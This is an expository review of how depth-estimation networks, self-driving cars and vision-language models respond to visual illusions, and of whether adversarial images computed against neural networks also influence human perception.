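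Some of the single-image errors may have nothing to do with the illusions. On the non-transparent parts of Booster, the three single-image networks in the table had between 15% and 23% of pixels wrong by more than 5 pixels. The datasets differ too much to subtract these rates from the illusion results, so a test needs matching scenes without the illusion. The error rate also depends on the measure. Depth Anything V2 placed 92.9% of the pixels in the illusion test within a factor of 1.25 of the true depth, but its failure rate on the stricter disparity test was 30.6%. If the true disparity is 60 pixels, an error of 6 pixels fails the stricter test but changes the distance by only about 10%.

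### Why stereo fails on glass and mirrors

Stereo depth relies on both cameras seeing the same point on a surface. When they face a mirror, they see a reflection instead. If a mirror is 2 metres away and reflects a wall 3 metres in front of it, the reflection appears to be 5 metres away. With the example cameras, the system would measure a disparity of 72 pixels instead of the correct 180 for the mirror's surface. Clear glass causes a similar error because the system matches whatever is behind it.

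Yao and colleagues therefore combined stereo with a single-image depth estimate from Depth Anything V2. They give a vision-language model, Qwen2-VL, the photograph, both depth maps, and a question about whether the scene contains transparent or reflective objects. Another network uses Qwen2-VL's internal features to map how much to trust stereo at each point. The system then scales and shifts the single-image depth to match stereo, giving priority to areas where stereo seems reliable, and combines the two.

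This lowered the error rate in transparent regions to 36.5%, compared with 45.8% for the best existing stereo method tested. In a separate comparison of design choices, a stereo-only version of the system had an error rate of 61.3%. Adding depth and features from Depth Anything V2 reduced it to 45.9%, and using the vision-language model to guide the combination reduced it to 36.5%. The second depth estimate therefore accounted for more of the improvement than the vision-language model's guidance.

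The vision-language model mainly corrects the weaknesses of stereo. The team asks it about glass and mirrors because they found misleading textures hard to describe in words. On paintings, pictures and screens, the combined method did slightly worse than all three ordinary stereo methods in the table. It also needs two cameras and a large extra model, which Nguyen and colleagues criticise for the amount of computation it requires.

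A system that combines stereo and single-image depth estimates could also rely on the wrong one. *Stereo Anywhere* (2024) introduced a test for this, with 26 scenes in which flat patterns look like holes or transparent surfaces. These scenes easily fool single-image methods, so they can show whether a combined system still uses the correct stereo evidence.

### Street art with and without its surroundings

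Nguyen and colleagues collected 468 photographs of street art, murals and large advertisements for their benchmark, 3D-Mirage. About 80% are outdoor scenes. They outlined each illusion by hand, leaving out any real people or objects in front of it. They also took four random crops from each photograph, making 1,872 pairs of a full image and a crop. The illusion had to fill at least 40% of each crop.

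The photographs have no measured depths, so the team measured false relief from the shape of the depth map. Take three neighbouring depth values a, b and c. Their second difference is

$$a - 2b + c$$

For 5, 6 and 7 it is zero, as it should be for a smooth slope. For 5, 8 and 7 it is −4, which indicates a bump. The team rescaled the values within each illusion, calculated the size of the second differences and added up the largest 10%. If tᵢ is the pair of totals for the full image and the crop in example i, the Deviation Composite Score (DCS) is

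$$\text{DCS} = \left\|\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} t_i\right\| + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\|t_i\|$$

A higher score means more false relief. A companion measure, the Confusion Composite Score (CCS), is based on the difference aᵢ between the average response in the full image and in the crop, divided by √2:

$$\text{CCS} = \left|\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} a_i\right| + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}|a_i|$$

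To check the scores, the team removed the illusions from four scenes with an image editor. The DCS was 861 with the illusions and 54 without them. Adding noise to the edited images raised it to 65 at most. This comparison is better evidence than a high error rate alone that the illusions cause the false relief, although four scenes are a small sample.

All 17 existing networks that Nguyen and colleagues tested showed false relief, with DCS values from 460 to 2,083. The large version of Depth Anything V2 scored 995 and its predecessor 495, but this doesn't necessarily mean the older network was fooled half as badly. They found that the newer one drew sharper false edges, which raise the score. The score also doesn't measure the depth of a false hole in metres. Comparing networks with different kinds of output needs extra caution, because a flat slanted surface has second differences of zero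 in inverse depth but not in metres.

Removing the surroundings generally made the illusions stronger. In one driving scene, Depth Anything V2 correctly showed the road as flat when given the full photograph, but showed large obstacles when given only the painted part. Versions of the network trained on outdoor scenes were more sensitive to cropping than those trained on indoor scenes. When an outdoor version was not fooled by an illusion, it often seemed to rely on the horizon or a kerb. These features help people too, but they may drop out of a camera's view when it gets close to the picture or another car blocks them.

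Both research teams chose pictures that look three-dimensional to people, but neither measured how much depth people saw in them. The results show that people and networks can make errors in the same direction, but not that the errors are equally large or that the same changes to the picture affect both.

### Training a network to flatten the picture

Nguyen and colleagues also trained Depth Anything V2 to resist these illusions. They kept one copy unchanged as a teacher and added about 4 million adjustable weights to a second copy. Within an illusion, the training penalised false relief and pulled the predicted depth towards planes fitted to the teacher's estimates just outside the illusion. Everywhere else, it penalised differences from the teacher's estimates. The team mixed in ordinary street photographs to make the network less likely to flatten everything.

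On 47 held-out test scenes, the DCS fell from 995 to 59 and the CCS fell by 87%. The large improvement in the DCS is unsurprising because the training directly penalised second differences. The measured scenes from Yao and colleagues provided a more independent test. Without any training on that dataset, the share of pixels with errors above 5 pixels fell from 30.6% to 6.6%.

The next table shows why flatness alone is a poor measure of success. DA-2K tests whether a network can tell which of two points in an ordinary image is nearer, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

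| Training method | DCS on 3D-Mirage | Accuracy on DA-2K |
|---|---|---|
| No flattening of illusions | 989 | 97.1% |
| Full method | 59 | 96.1% |
| Flattening without the penalty for differences from the teacher | 43 | 94.0% |
| Simple retraining of the whole encoder | 28 | 58.5% |

The last network predicted the least false relief but was nearly useless at ordering ordinary points by depth. The full method scored about one percentage point lower on DA-2K than the version that did not flatten illusions, and had almost the same accuracy in indoor and driving scenes.

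A painted hole and a real hole can produce the same photograph, so a network that has learned to treat such images as paintings might miss a real hole. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested potholes, kerbs or speed bumps, where a mistake would matter most. Their network still failed on some illusions, including a prominent painted cube and a distant photorealistic scene.

### A road printed on a wall

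In March 2025, the YouTuber Mark Rober tested whether a Tesla Model Y would stop for a foam wall printed with a picture of the road behind it. Glon (2025), in *Tesla Autopilot Fails Wile E. Coyote Test*, reports that the wall covered the full width of the road and blended well with the landscape. In daylight, Rober switched on Tesla's driver-assistance system, Autopilot, at 40 miles per hour, and the car drove through the wall. A Lexus prototype with lidar stopped in front of it.

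Some Tesla supporters claimed Autopilot had been off. Electrek's *Tesla fans expose Tesla's own shadiness in attempt to defend Autopilot crash* describes raw footage in which Autopilot was on but switched itself off a fraction of a second before the impact. According to The Express Tribune, Rober said it switched off 17 frames before the car hit the wall and his feet were off the pedals. At 30 frames per second, 17 frames would be a little over half a second, or about 10 metres of travel. Electrek suggests the system detected the collision too late, which is possible, but the footage does not show why Autopilot switched off.

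Other objections are harder to answer. Dnistran (2025), in *Another YouTuber Attempted To Fool Tesla's FSD With A Fake Wall*, notes that Rober used Autopilot rather than the more advanced Full Self-Driving (FSD), that he filmed several takes, and that the lidar company Luminar supplied the other car. PetaPixel's *Tesla Autopilot Car Drove Into a Giant Photo of a Road* adds that the video does not show how Tesla's newest system would have performed, and questions whether anyone would put such a wall on a road. Rober tested only one Tesla with one software version, so his demonstration cannot give a failure rate.

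It is also weak evidence that the picture caused the failure. None of the trials that Glon describes used a plain wall of the same size. If the car had also hit a plain wall, the likely explanation would be difficulty with unfamiliar obstacles rather than false depth. Rober also had no access to the car's internal depth estimates. Autopilot might have placed the wall at the distance of the painted road, or it might have measured the wall's distance correctly but failed to treat it as an obstacle.

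Rober argued that a person would notice small inconsistencies in the picture and stop, according to Popular Science's *Man tests if Tesla on Autopilot will slam through foam wall*. That is plausible, especially since a driver sees the picture expand as the car approaches, but Rober did not test it with drivers who were unaware of the wall. The car's cameras were also moving, so evidence from motion was available in principle, but the crash does not show whether the software used it.

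### Repeating the test with newer software

Another YouTuber, Kyle Paul, repeated the test later that month with FSD on. PetaPixel's *YouTuber Tests Whether Tesla Cybertruck is Fooled by Giant Photo* (2025) identifies the vehicles as a 2022 Model Y and a 2025 Cybertruck. According to Dnistran, the Model Y ran FSD 12.5.4.2 on Tesla's older Hardware 3 computer, and Paul had to brake on every run. The Cybertruck, with the newer Hardware 4 and FSD 13, stopped by itself every time, and the wall appeared on its screen well in advance.

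The Model Y's failures show that the problem was not limited to basic Autopilot. Futurism quotes Paul as saying that the car's display showed the wall only when the car was almost touching it. The display does not show everything the software calculates, but the wall's late appearance is consistent with the car's failure to brake.

The Cybertruck's success is harder to explain, because its cameras, computer and software were all different. MotorBiscuit also notes that the Cybertruck's runs took place in the evening. The change in light could have made the printed road match the real one less well, or cast a shadow that revealed the wall. Testing both vehicles in the same light would have ruled this out. Installing the same software on both, if Tesla supported that, would have helped to separate the effect of the software from that of the hardware.

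S&P Global AutoTechInsight's *Tesla rolls out FSD v14.3 update with MLIR rewrite* reports that Tesla has since begun sending version 14.3 to cars with Hardware 4. There seems to be no published wall test of that version, so Rober's crash and the Cybertruck's stops don't show how it would respond to a painted wall.

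## Classic illusions shown to models

Classic line illusions are simpler than murals, and experimenters can easily reverse or remove their inducers, the parts of the drawing that cause the error. Three of these illusions are especially useful for comparing people and models on size, depth and context.

### Ponzo, Müller-Lyer and Ebbinghaus

The usual explanation of the Ponzo illusion is that people treat the converging lines as a sign of depth, so the upper of two equal bars looks farther away and therefore longer. By the camera formula, a bar twice as far away with the same length in the image must be twice as long. People see a much smaller difference, perhaps because other cues show that the drawing is flat. Photographs with rich perspective tend to produce a stronger illusion than two bare lines, which supports the depth explanation.

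A rival explanation, which does not involve depth, is that people judge each bar against the space around it. The upper bar nearly touches the slanting lines, while the lower one leaves wide gaps. The usual drawing cannot show which explanation is right, because the same lines suggest depth and set the gaps. A Ponzo drawing can also fail to produce the illusion in most people. Shinozaki, Doi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Vision-Language Models Distinguish between the Actual and Apparent Features*, showed one to 52 people, and only 28.9% saw a difference in length.

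The Müller-Lyer illusion consists of two equal lines with short fins at their ends. The line whose fins fold back over it like arrowheads looks shorter than the line whose fins spread outwards. The psychologist Richard Gregory compared the arrowheads to the near corner of a building and the outward fins to the far corner of a room. He argued that people see the line with outward fins as longer because they treat it as more distant. But the illusion also works when circles replace the fins, and circles do not look like corners. Another explanation, which also covers the circles, is that people can't fully separate a line from its ends, so outward fins pull their estimate of the line's length towards the length of the whole figure. Depth could still add to the effect when there are fins.

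In the Ebbinghaus illusion, a circle surrounded by small circles looks larger than an equal circle surrounded by large ones. The traditional explanation is that people judge size by contrast with whatever is nearby. However, the small circles are usually also closer to the central circle, and experiments have found that both the size and the distance of the surrounding circles affect the illusion.

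The measured strength of the Ebbinghaus illusion may also depend on the task. Aglioti, DeSouza and Goodale reported in 1995 that it affected people's judgements of a disc's size much more than how wide they opened their fingers when reaching for it. Later researchers questioned whether the two tasks were comparable. Experiments on models have a similar problem, because measuring a model's internal values, its output image or its answer to a question may give different results.

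### Networks trained for other tasks

Some networks produce distortions like those people experience, even though the networks were never trained on illusions. In *Convolutional Neural Networks Can Be Deceived by Visual Illusions* (2019), Gomez-Villa and colleagues used networks trained to remove noise or blur from photographs, or to correct their colours. These networks output an image, so the team could measure the illusion in its pixels. For example, two identical grey patches on different backgrounds could come out with different values, and the difference could be in the same direction that people report.

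A network that removes noise has to estimate each pixel partly from its neighbours, so the surroundings can change a patch's value even though nobody intended it.

Benjamin and colleagues (2019), in *Shared Visual Illusions between Humans and Artificial Neural Networks*, looked for similar biases in networks' internal responses. Shinozaki and colleagues cite both studies as evidence that networks, like people, are susceptible to illusions. This evidence consists of numbers in an output image or inside a network, so it doesn't establish that a network experiences anything. Gomez-Villa and colleagues studied brightness and colour, so their results don't predict how networks would respond to the Ponzo, Müller-Lyer or Ebbinghaus figures.

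### How "they are equal" can be right for the wrong reason

A vision-language model may have learned the textbook answers to famous illusions during training. Suppose it says that the two central circles in an Ebbinghaus figure are the same size, and both are in fact 60 pixels across. It may have compared the circles, or it may have recognised the figure and repeated the textbook answer.

To find out, the experimenter can enlarge the circle among the small neighbours to 72 pixels and ask again. The table gives the accuracy that different ways of answering would produce.

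| Way of answering | Both circles 60 pixels | Circles of 72 and 60 pixels | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compares the circles accurately | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Recognises the figure and repeats "equal" | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Is misled by the neighbours | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Guesses | 50% | 50% | 50% |

A correct answer on the original figure could come from accurate comparison or from recall, and the same average score over the original and altered figures could come from recall, an illusion or a guess. The direction of the change also matters. If the small neighbours make a 60-pixel circle look 10% larger, enlarging the other circle to 66 pixels makes the two look equal. A person might then wrongly answer "equal" because of the illusion rather than recall.

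Tomer Ullman used a related control in *The Illusion-Illusion* (2024). He showed vision-language models pictures that resemble famous illusions but do not mislead people, and the models often treated them as illusions. Shinozaki and colleagues point out that Ullman had no human participants and interpreted the models' open-ended answers himself.

Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, ran a larger test with fixed answers. They made 132 drawings of six illusions, including the three described above, and rendered each at three resolutions, giving 396 images. The textbook answer was right for half of the images. In the rest, they changed the lengths, sizes or angles to create a difference intended to be easy for people to see.

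All five models could name the illusions and give the textbook answers. GPT-4.1 was right on 92.17% of the original images and 5.05% of the modified ones, and o3 and o4-mini had similar scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 73.16% on the originals and 26.52% on the modified images. Only Claude 3.7 Sonnet did better on the modified images, with 65.91% against 42.68% on the originals. Average accuracy across the five models was 78.02% on the originals and 23.74% on the modified images, which suggests that most of them were recalling the textbook answers.

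But recall does not explain the results for every figure. In the vertical-horizontal illusion, an upright line looks longer than an equal horizontal one. Vo and colleagues found that the models made the same mistake as people on the original version and did better on the modified one. They also tested GPT-5 and Grok 4, which averaged 48.48% and 51.39% over all the illusion images. As the table shows, averages near 50% could come from recall, an illusion or guessing.

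### Removing the inducers

A model might answer "equal" about an altered figure because it cannot see a small difference. *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) checked for this with control images that kept the same lines or circles but removed the elements that induce the illusion. Its test, VI-Probe, covers 27 illusions and 15 models. For each image, the researchers asked whether the two targets were the same and, separately, whether they were different. A model had to answer both questions correctly, so random answers would succeed only a quarter of the time.

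GPT-5 answered correctly on 91.72% of the original figures but only 4.45% of the altered ones. Without the inducers, its accuracy was 96.55% on the originals and 52.24% on the altered versions. It therefore missed many real differences even in plain drawings, but far more when the inducers were present.

To compare models, Sun and colleagues divide the drop in accuracy on illusion figures by the drop on controls. If A is accuracy, the ratio is

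$$R = \frac{|A_{\text{original}}-A_{\text{altered}}|}{|A_{\text{original control}}-A_{\text{altered control}}|+0.001}$$

For GPT-5, R is 87.27 points divided by 44.31, or 1.97. They interpret a value well above 1 as memory overriding vision and a low value as weak vision or reliance on the current image. But R combines four accuracies and ignores the direction of each difference, so models that fail in very different ways can have similar values. The separate accuracies are more informative. The next table gives them for the 11 size illusions, which include versions of Ponzo, Müller-Lyer and Ebbinghaus.

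| Model | Illusion figure, targets equal | Illusion figure, targets different | No inducers, targets equal | No inducers, targets different |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.35% | 1.98% | 100% | 59.92% |
| GPT-5, told to ignore prior knowledge | 14.05% | 65.95% | 100% | 65.37% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 94.21% | 2.23% | 100% | 15.62% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 26.45% | 72.31% | 90.91% | 78.10% |
| GPT-5-Nano | 19.01% | 66.03% | 25.62% | 81.65% |

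GPT-5's results without the extra instruction fit recall well. It correctly reported the difference in most plain drawings but almost never in a famous figure. Qwen3-VL-32B had similar results on the illusion figures, but it also missed most of the differences in the plain drawings, so much of its failure could come from poor discrimination or a general tendency to answer "equal". GPT-5-Nano had trouble with equal targets even without inducers, so we can infer little about illusions from its errors on the original figures.

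Claude Haiku 4.5 usually recognised that two targets were equal in a plain drawing, but not when inducers surrounded them. Sun and colleagues attribute the model's results to reliance on the current image rather than memory. Even if that is right, it does not mean the model judged the sizes accurately, because its errors on equal targets are what an illusion would produce.

The instruction to ignore prior knowledge had a similar effect on GPT-5. Sun and colleagues conclude that it switched the model from recall to visual analysis. But accurate analysis should have found the targets equal in the original figures, as GPT-5 did in the plain drawings. Its accuracy on the original figures fell to 14.05%. The inducers may have distorted GPT-5's comparison, or the prompt may have led it to call the targets unequal whenever it recognised an illusion. Questions about whether two targets are equal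 cannot distinguish between these explanations, because the answers do not show which target the model judged to be larger.

Sun and colleagues report that GPT-5's accuracy on altered controls fell from 70% to 25% as the alteration became stronger, even though a larger difference in size ought to be easier to see. This drop needs explaining before the result can support a conclusion about memory.

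### Asking what is there and how it looks

"Which circle is bigger?" can be a question about the circles' actual sizes or about how big they look. Shinozaki and colleagues asked both questions explicitly. Their final set had 28 original figures covering 14 illusions, 28 altered figures in which the real difference matched the apparent one, and a control for each figure without the inducers, the elements that cause the illusion.

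GPT-4o answered both questions correctly for 21 of the 28 original figures, and Claude 3.5 for 17. On altered versions of the figures each model got right, GPT-4o answered both questions correctly for only 3 of 21, and Claude 3.5 for none of 17. Most often, the models correctly reported that one target looked larger but wrongly claimed that the two were really the same size, which is the standard description of an illusion. The most common human answer was right for every altered figure, though some participants may have been wrong.

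The controls give mixed evidence for recall. GPT-4o got both questions right for 11 of the 21 figures without inducers, compared with 3 with them. Claude 3.5 improved only from 0 to 2 of 17, so most of its mistakes occurred even without a recognisable illusion. Shinozaki and colleagues suggest that the models may tend to call similar shapes equal.

*Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder* (Watanabe, 2026) also separated fact from appearance, but varied the instructions much more. In October 2026, Watanabe tested Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, each with and without thinking (reasoning generated before the answer). He drew 300 new images of 25 illusions and collected 460,800 answers. He used eight kinds of prompt, ranging from one that made a false statement about the figure, through one that named it, to one that gave the true answer.

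When asked for the physical fact, Sonnet gave the illusion answer less than 1% of the time, and Haiku gave it 3% of the time with thinking and 13% without. In drawings without inducers, where the two sides really differed by 10%, Sonnet and Haiku with thinking identified the larger or lighter side in at least 99% of cases, and Haiku without thinking did so in 77%.

The illusion answers returned when the question was about appearance. Even after a prompt had stated that two lines were the same length, asking which one "looks longer" produced illusion answers in 71% to 89% of cases across the four settings. The wording itself encourages a model to pick a side, so Watanabe also drew each figure with its inducers reversed. In the reversed Müller-Lyer figure, for example, the two lines exchange fins. He then calculated

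$$D = \frac{n_{\text{illusion side}}}{n_{\text{illusion side}}+n_{\text{other side}}}$$

over both versions. A model that always prefers the top line scores 0.5, and a model whose answers always follow the inducers scores 1. These are the values after the prompt had given the true answer:

| Illusion | Haiku 5.5 | Haiku 5.5, thinking | Sonnet 5.5 | Sonnet 5.5, thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller-Lyer | 0.41 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
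| Ponzo | 0.52 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Ebbinghaus | 0.64 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Sonnet's answers followed the inducers perfectly in the Müller-Lyer and Ebbinghaus figures but not in the Ponzo figure. It may have named the upper bar whichever way the lines converged, because that is the textbook answer or because height in the image suggested distance. Watanabe's Ponzo drawings could also have been too weak to mislead people, since he collected no human data to check this.

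### Does recall explain everything?

Sonnet's answers on the Müller-Lyer and Ebbinghaus figures changed when the inducers changed, so a fixed textbook answer cannot explain them. Its responses to false statements in the prompt are also hard to explain that way. When Sonnet named a side on figures without inducers, it named the one that the prompt had falsely described as larger 84% of the time. When the models named a side on illusion figures, they contradicted the prompt and named the illusion side 81% to 87% of the time.

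Recall still explains some of the results. The Kanizsa figure has three notched discs that make people see a triangle. When Watanabe turned the notches outwards, which should remove the triangle, the models reported one anyway 90% to 100% of the time. They also reported movement in two motion illusions that had been altered so that they should look stationary. In an earlier check, the illusion's name and usual answer had appeared in summaries of the models' thinking before the models responded.

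A model could also apply a general rule instead of recalling a fixed answer. If it has learned that outward fins make a line look longer, it can find the fins and name the correct side in both versions of the Müller-Lyer figure. It would then score a perfect D without any distortion in its estimate of length. Watanabe acknowledges that his data cannot distinguish an illusion from learned knowledge of how people describe these figures.

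A graded test might show whether a model only applies the verbal rule. An experimenter could gradually lengthen the line without outward fins. If outward fins make a line look 10% longer to people, they should start to choose the other line once it is more than about 10% longer. A model that only applies the rule would keep choosing the line with outward fins even when the other was obviously longer. The experimenter could also shorten the fins and check whether the switching point moves for the model as it does for people. Watanabe's published code can vary the length and angle of the fins.

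### Changing the image before the model sees it

In *Illusion-Aware Visual Preprocessing and Anti-Illusion Prompting for Classic Illusion Understanding*, Zha, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to improve models' answers without retraining. Their system identifies the type of illusion from keywords in the question, then alters the image to make the comparison easier. For an Ebbinghaus figure, it removes the surrounding circles, mirrors the left half and lays it over the right half. Circles 60 and 72 pixels across would leave a ring 6 pixels wide, while equal circles would leave none. The model then has to detect a ring instead of comparing two sizes.

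The system used Claude Opus 4.6 with a majority vote over five answers and came second in a competition with 630 test images. It was right on 98.57% of the original figures and 82.38% of the altered ones, an average of 90.48%. For most Müller-Lyer and Ponzo figures, the team relied on the prompt instead of preprocessing the image. One such prompt told the model to answer "not equal" only if the difference was "truly dramatic", which would help with original figures but could make the model miss smaller differences in altered ones.

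Zha and colleagues attribute the improvement mainly to preprocessing, but their results are less clear. Successive improvements to the preprocessing raised average accuracy from 56.67% to 73.10%. Adding the specialised prompts and voting then raised it to 90.48%, the largest single step. Voting alone had added only 3.4 points in a preliminary test, so the prompts probably accounted for much of the rise to 90.48%. However, they may have worked well only because the images had already been altered.

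The comparison with simpler methods is also uncertain. The team reports 98.41% accuracy for its full system on 63 images, compared with 62.75% for Claude Opus 4.6 without help. However, all six scores for the simpler methods match whole numbers of correct answers out of 51, which suggests that the team did not test every method on the same images. The remedy also depends on knowing the type of illusion in advance, so it would not carry over easily to an unfamiliar figure or an ordinary photograph.

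The newest models in these experiments are Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. None of them included GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 4 Argon or Grok 4.6. Watanabe's test with reversed inducers has so far covered only Anthropic's models.

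## Do adversarial images affect people?

Testing people on adversarial images is harder than showing a model a visual illusion, because nobody can compute an image designed to fool a particular brain. Researchers therefore compute images that fool neural networks and test whether they also affect people.

### Brief glimpses

In an early experiment, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues computed each perturbation against ten convolutional networks at once, because an image that fools several networks is more likely to fool another (*Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, 2018). They also added a layer that blurs the image more towards its edges, as the human eye does, so that the perturbation would not depend on detail people cannot see.

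Each of the 38 participants saw a picture for 63 milliseconds (71 in some sessions), followed by 200 milliseconds of high-contrast patterns. They then pressed one of two buttons to choose between two animals or vegetables, such as cat and dog. The perturbation changed pixel values by up to 32 brightness steps out of 255, four times the common limit of 8. People could see it, but it was generally too weak to change what viewers would call the picture if they had more time.

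As a control, the team turned the perturbation upside down before adding it to the picture. This kept its strength but broke its match with the image. The inverted perturbation changed two test networks' answers on fewer than 1.5% of images. People made more mistakes with the adversarial version than with the control. The difference was clear for cats and dogs and for vegetables, and borderline for spiders and snakes. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment with the same design and number of participants, in which the adversarial version raised the error rate by an estimated 4 to 9 percentage points.

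People may make extra mistakes because a perturbation hides parts of the animal, rather than because they see a different one. A perturbation fitted to a picture of a cat, for example, may hide the cat's ears better than an upside-down one does. Elsayed and colleagues therefore included trials in which both answers were wrong. They might perturb an aeroplane towards "dog", by up to 40 steps, and ask whether it was a cat or a dog. Hiding parts of an aeroplane gives people no reason to prefer "dog", but they chose the target class significantly more than half the time in all three groups of images. The bias was significant only when they answered quickly.

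Elsayed and colleagues noticed that the perturbations often broke up or strengthened edges and altered texture, but did not test which of these changes affected people.

### Guessing the machine's label

Zhou and Firestone (2018), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, tested whether people could predict a network's mistakes. They told participants that a machine sometimes gave surprising answers to pictures, and in seven of eight experiments they asked people to work out the machine's answer. In the other, they asked what the picture was. About 200 people took part in each experiment except the last, which had about 400. Participants had no time limit.

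The pictures came from earlier attacks that did not account for human vision. Many were fooling images, patterns that do not look like any ordinary object but that a network confidently labels as one. The table gives the average share of pictures on which people agreed with the network.

| Pictures | Choice | Agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fooling images | Network's label or a random one | 74.2% | 50% |
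| Fooling images | Network's first or second choice | 61.6% | 50% |
| Fooling images | Guess the network's label from 48 | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Fooling images | "What is this?", with 48 labels | 10.0% | 2.1% |
| Images like television static | Which of eight images fits a label | 29.0% | 12.5% |
| Altered handwritten digits | Any digit except the original | 16.0% | 11.1% |
| Photographs with a small patch in one corner | Network's label or a random one | 73.5% | 50% |
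| 3D objects with altered surfaces | Network's label or a random one | 59.6% | 50% |

These averages come mostly from a later reanalysis in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers, 2020). Zhou and Firestone had instead emphasised the share of participants who beat chance, which was 98% in the first experiment and about 90% in the two with 48 labels.

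The two measures can differ greatly. A person who guesses among 48 labels for 48 pictures will match the network once on average. Zhou and Firestone counted everyone with at least two matches, and half of those with exactly one. If k is the number of matches, the share of blindfolded participants who would count as agreeing with the network is

$$P(k\ge 2)+\tfrac{1}{2}P(k=1)\approx 0.264+0.186=0.45$$

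In the two experiments with 48 labels, none of the 335 people agreed with the network on even half of the pictures. But average agreement was almost five times chance, so the effect is real. Most people did somewhat better than guessing, on a small share of the pictures.

People can also predict a network's answer without making the same mistake. In the experiment with digits, someone might look at a 4 with a few altered pixels, see a 4, and then have to pick another digit. Correctly guessing that the network answered 7 does not mean that the 4 looked like a 7 to them. The "What is this?" experiment came closer to ordinary recognition, but participants still had to choose one of the 48 labels, even if they recognised nothing.

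Zhou and Firestone accept that people probably did not truly recognise most of the objects. They compare the task to seeing a cloud that looks like a dog, which nobody thinks is a dog. A classifier cannot express the difference between looking like a dog and being one, because it has to pick a label from its list. On this view, some strange classifications may result as much from having to pick a label as from the way the network processes the image.

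### Different pictures and answer options

If people agree with the network only because of rough similarities in colour or form, they should agree less often when the other answer options share those similarities. Dujmović and colleagues tested this with ten of the fooling images. One showed a fluorescent orange curve, which the network called a volcano with over 99% confidence. Some participants chose among volcano, lighter, missile and table lamp, all of which can include such a curve, while others chose among volcano and three random labels. Agreement with the network was 49.8% with random labels and 28.5% with similar ones. Chance was 25% in both cases.

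The researchers picked the similar labels by eye to make the task difficult, so 28.5% is not a neutral estimate of how often people agree with a network. But the network had ranked its label above all 999 alternatives, including these three. It could evidently single out one class from the picture, while people could only narrow the answer down to several.

Agreement also depended on which image represented a class. It was well above chance when Dujmović and colleagues used the fooling images that other participants had rated most like the named object, and below chance when they used those rated least like it, although the network was equally confident about both sets. In another experiment, they made their own static-like images to fool two ImageNet networks and asked people which of three images fitted a label. People performed at chance, and no single image produced agreement significantly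 above chance.

Because those images might have exploited the quirks of one or two networks, the team collected 20 images that fooled at least nine of ten networks. With similar-looking answer options, two randomly chosen networks gave the same label more than 90% of the time, but a network and a person agreed only about 10% of the time.

### The limits of human sight

People may not respond to a perturbation because their eyes don't detect it. Zhou and Firestone argue that this reveals little about how people recognise objects. In some copies of a famous adversarial image, a panda that a network labels a gibbon, the perturbation is too small to change any pixel value on a monitor. A fair comparison has to give people and networks the same usable information, which is why the 2018 experiment included a blurring layer.

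Dujmović and colleagues reply that eyesight cannot be the main explanation. People could match some fooling images to a label but not others, even though the same method produced both, and there is no reason to think that only the unmatched images depended on invisible detail. Networks also fail when an attacker changes an object's colours or turns it to an unusual angle, and people can see those changes. The reply is convincing for visible attacks, but it does not establish how much of a faint perturbation reaches the brain.

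### Faint changes with unlimited viewing

Veerabadran and colleagues tested perturbations of 2, 4, 8 and 16 brightness steps. They showed people two altered versions of the same photograph side by side and let them look for as long as they liked, rather than flashing a picture. For example, one version of an omelette might be perturbed towards "cat" and the other towards "truck", and people had to choose which looked more like a cat.

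Three experiments, with almost 400 people in each, compared different pairs:

- One version moved the network towards the photograph's true class and the other moved it away. People chose the first slightly more often, but it might only have looked sharper.
- One version carried a perturbation towards a wrong class, and the other carried the same perturbation flipped left to right. The flipped one might have been less noticeable, although a further test suggested that people were not simply choosing the more distorted picture.
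- Each version carried a perturbation towards a different wrong class, as with the omelette. People's choices changed with the question, so a general preference for one picture cannot explain the result.

In all three experiments, people's choices matched the network's about 3 to 7 percentage points more often than chance. With perturbations of only 2 steps, people in the third experiment chose the predicted picture on 52% of trials. A network not used to compute the perturbations chose it on 85.3%.

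A simple calculation helps to interpret these figures. Suppose the perturbation decides a share s of the choices and the rest are guesses. The score is then s + (1 − s)/2, so

$$s = 2\times\text{score} - 1$$

A score of 52% gives s = 4%, and a score of 85.3% gives 70.6%. Real choices are probably less clear-cut, since a weak signal could tilt every decision a little. Either way, a study with hundreds of participants can detect an influence that no individual would notice.

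Elsayed and Mozer (2024) report in *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too* that participants typically felt they were choosing arbitrarily and still saw the original object clearly, so the 52% result does not mean that 52% of people saw a cat. Veerabadran and colleagues found that people made relatively few mistakes when classifying single altered pictures, even at 16 steps. When people must choose between two nearly identical pictures of an omelette, the omelette gives them no reason to prefer either one, so a very weak signal can decide the answer. In ordinary recognition, the omelette would overwhelm that signal.

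Even the faintest perturbation, of 2 steps, affected people's decisions, so the eye does not filter out all of the information in it.

In a further experiment, people chose between perturbations from a convolutional network and from one based on self-attention. They more often judged the self-attention version to look like the target class. The self-attention perturbations contained stronger edges, and people's preferences correlated weakly with edge strength (0.16). The self-attention network also had a slightly higher shape bias (46.9% compared with 41.7%), so shape may be part of the explanation, but the two networks differed in other ways too.

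### Changing what people report

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, obtained much larger effects by computing perturbations against adversarially trained networks. Online participants saw a picture for 200 milliseconds, with no masking pattern after it, and chose from nine categories, such as dog, bird and crab. At the largest perturbation, about 90% of answers did not match the original category. When the team designed perturbations to push people toward a particular wrong category, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with about 11% by chance.

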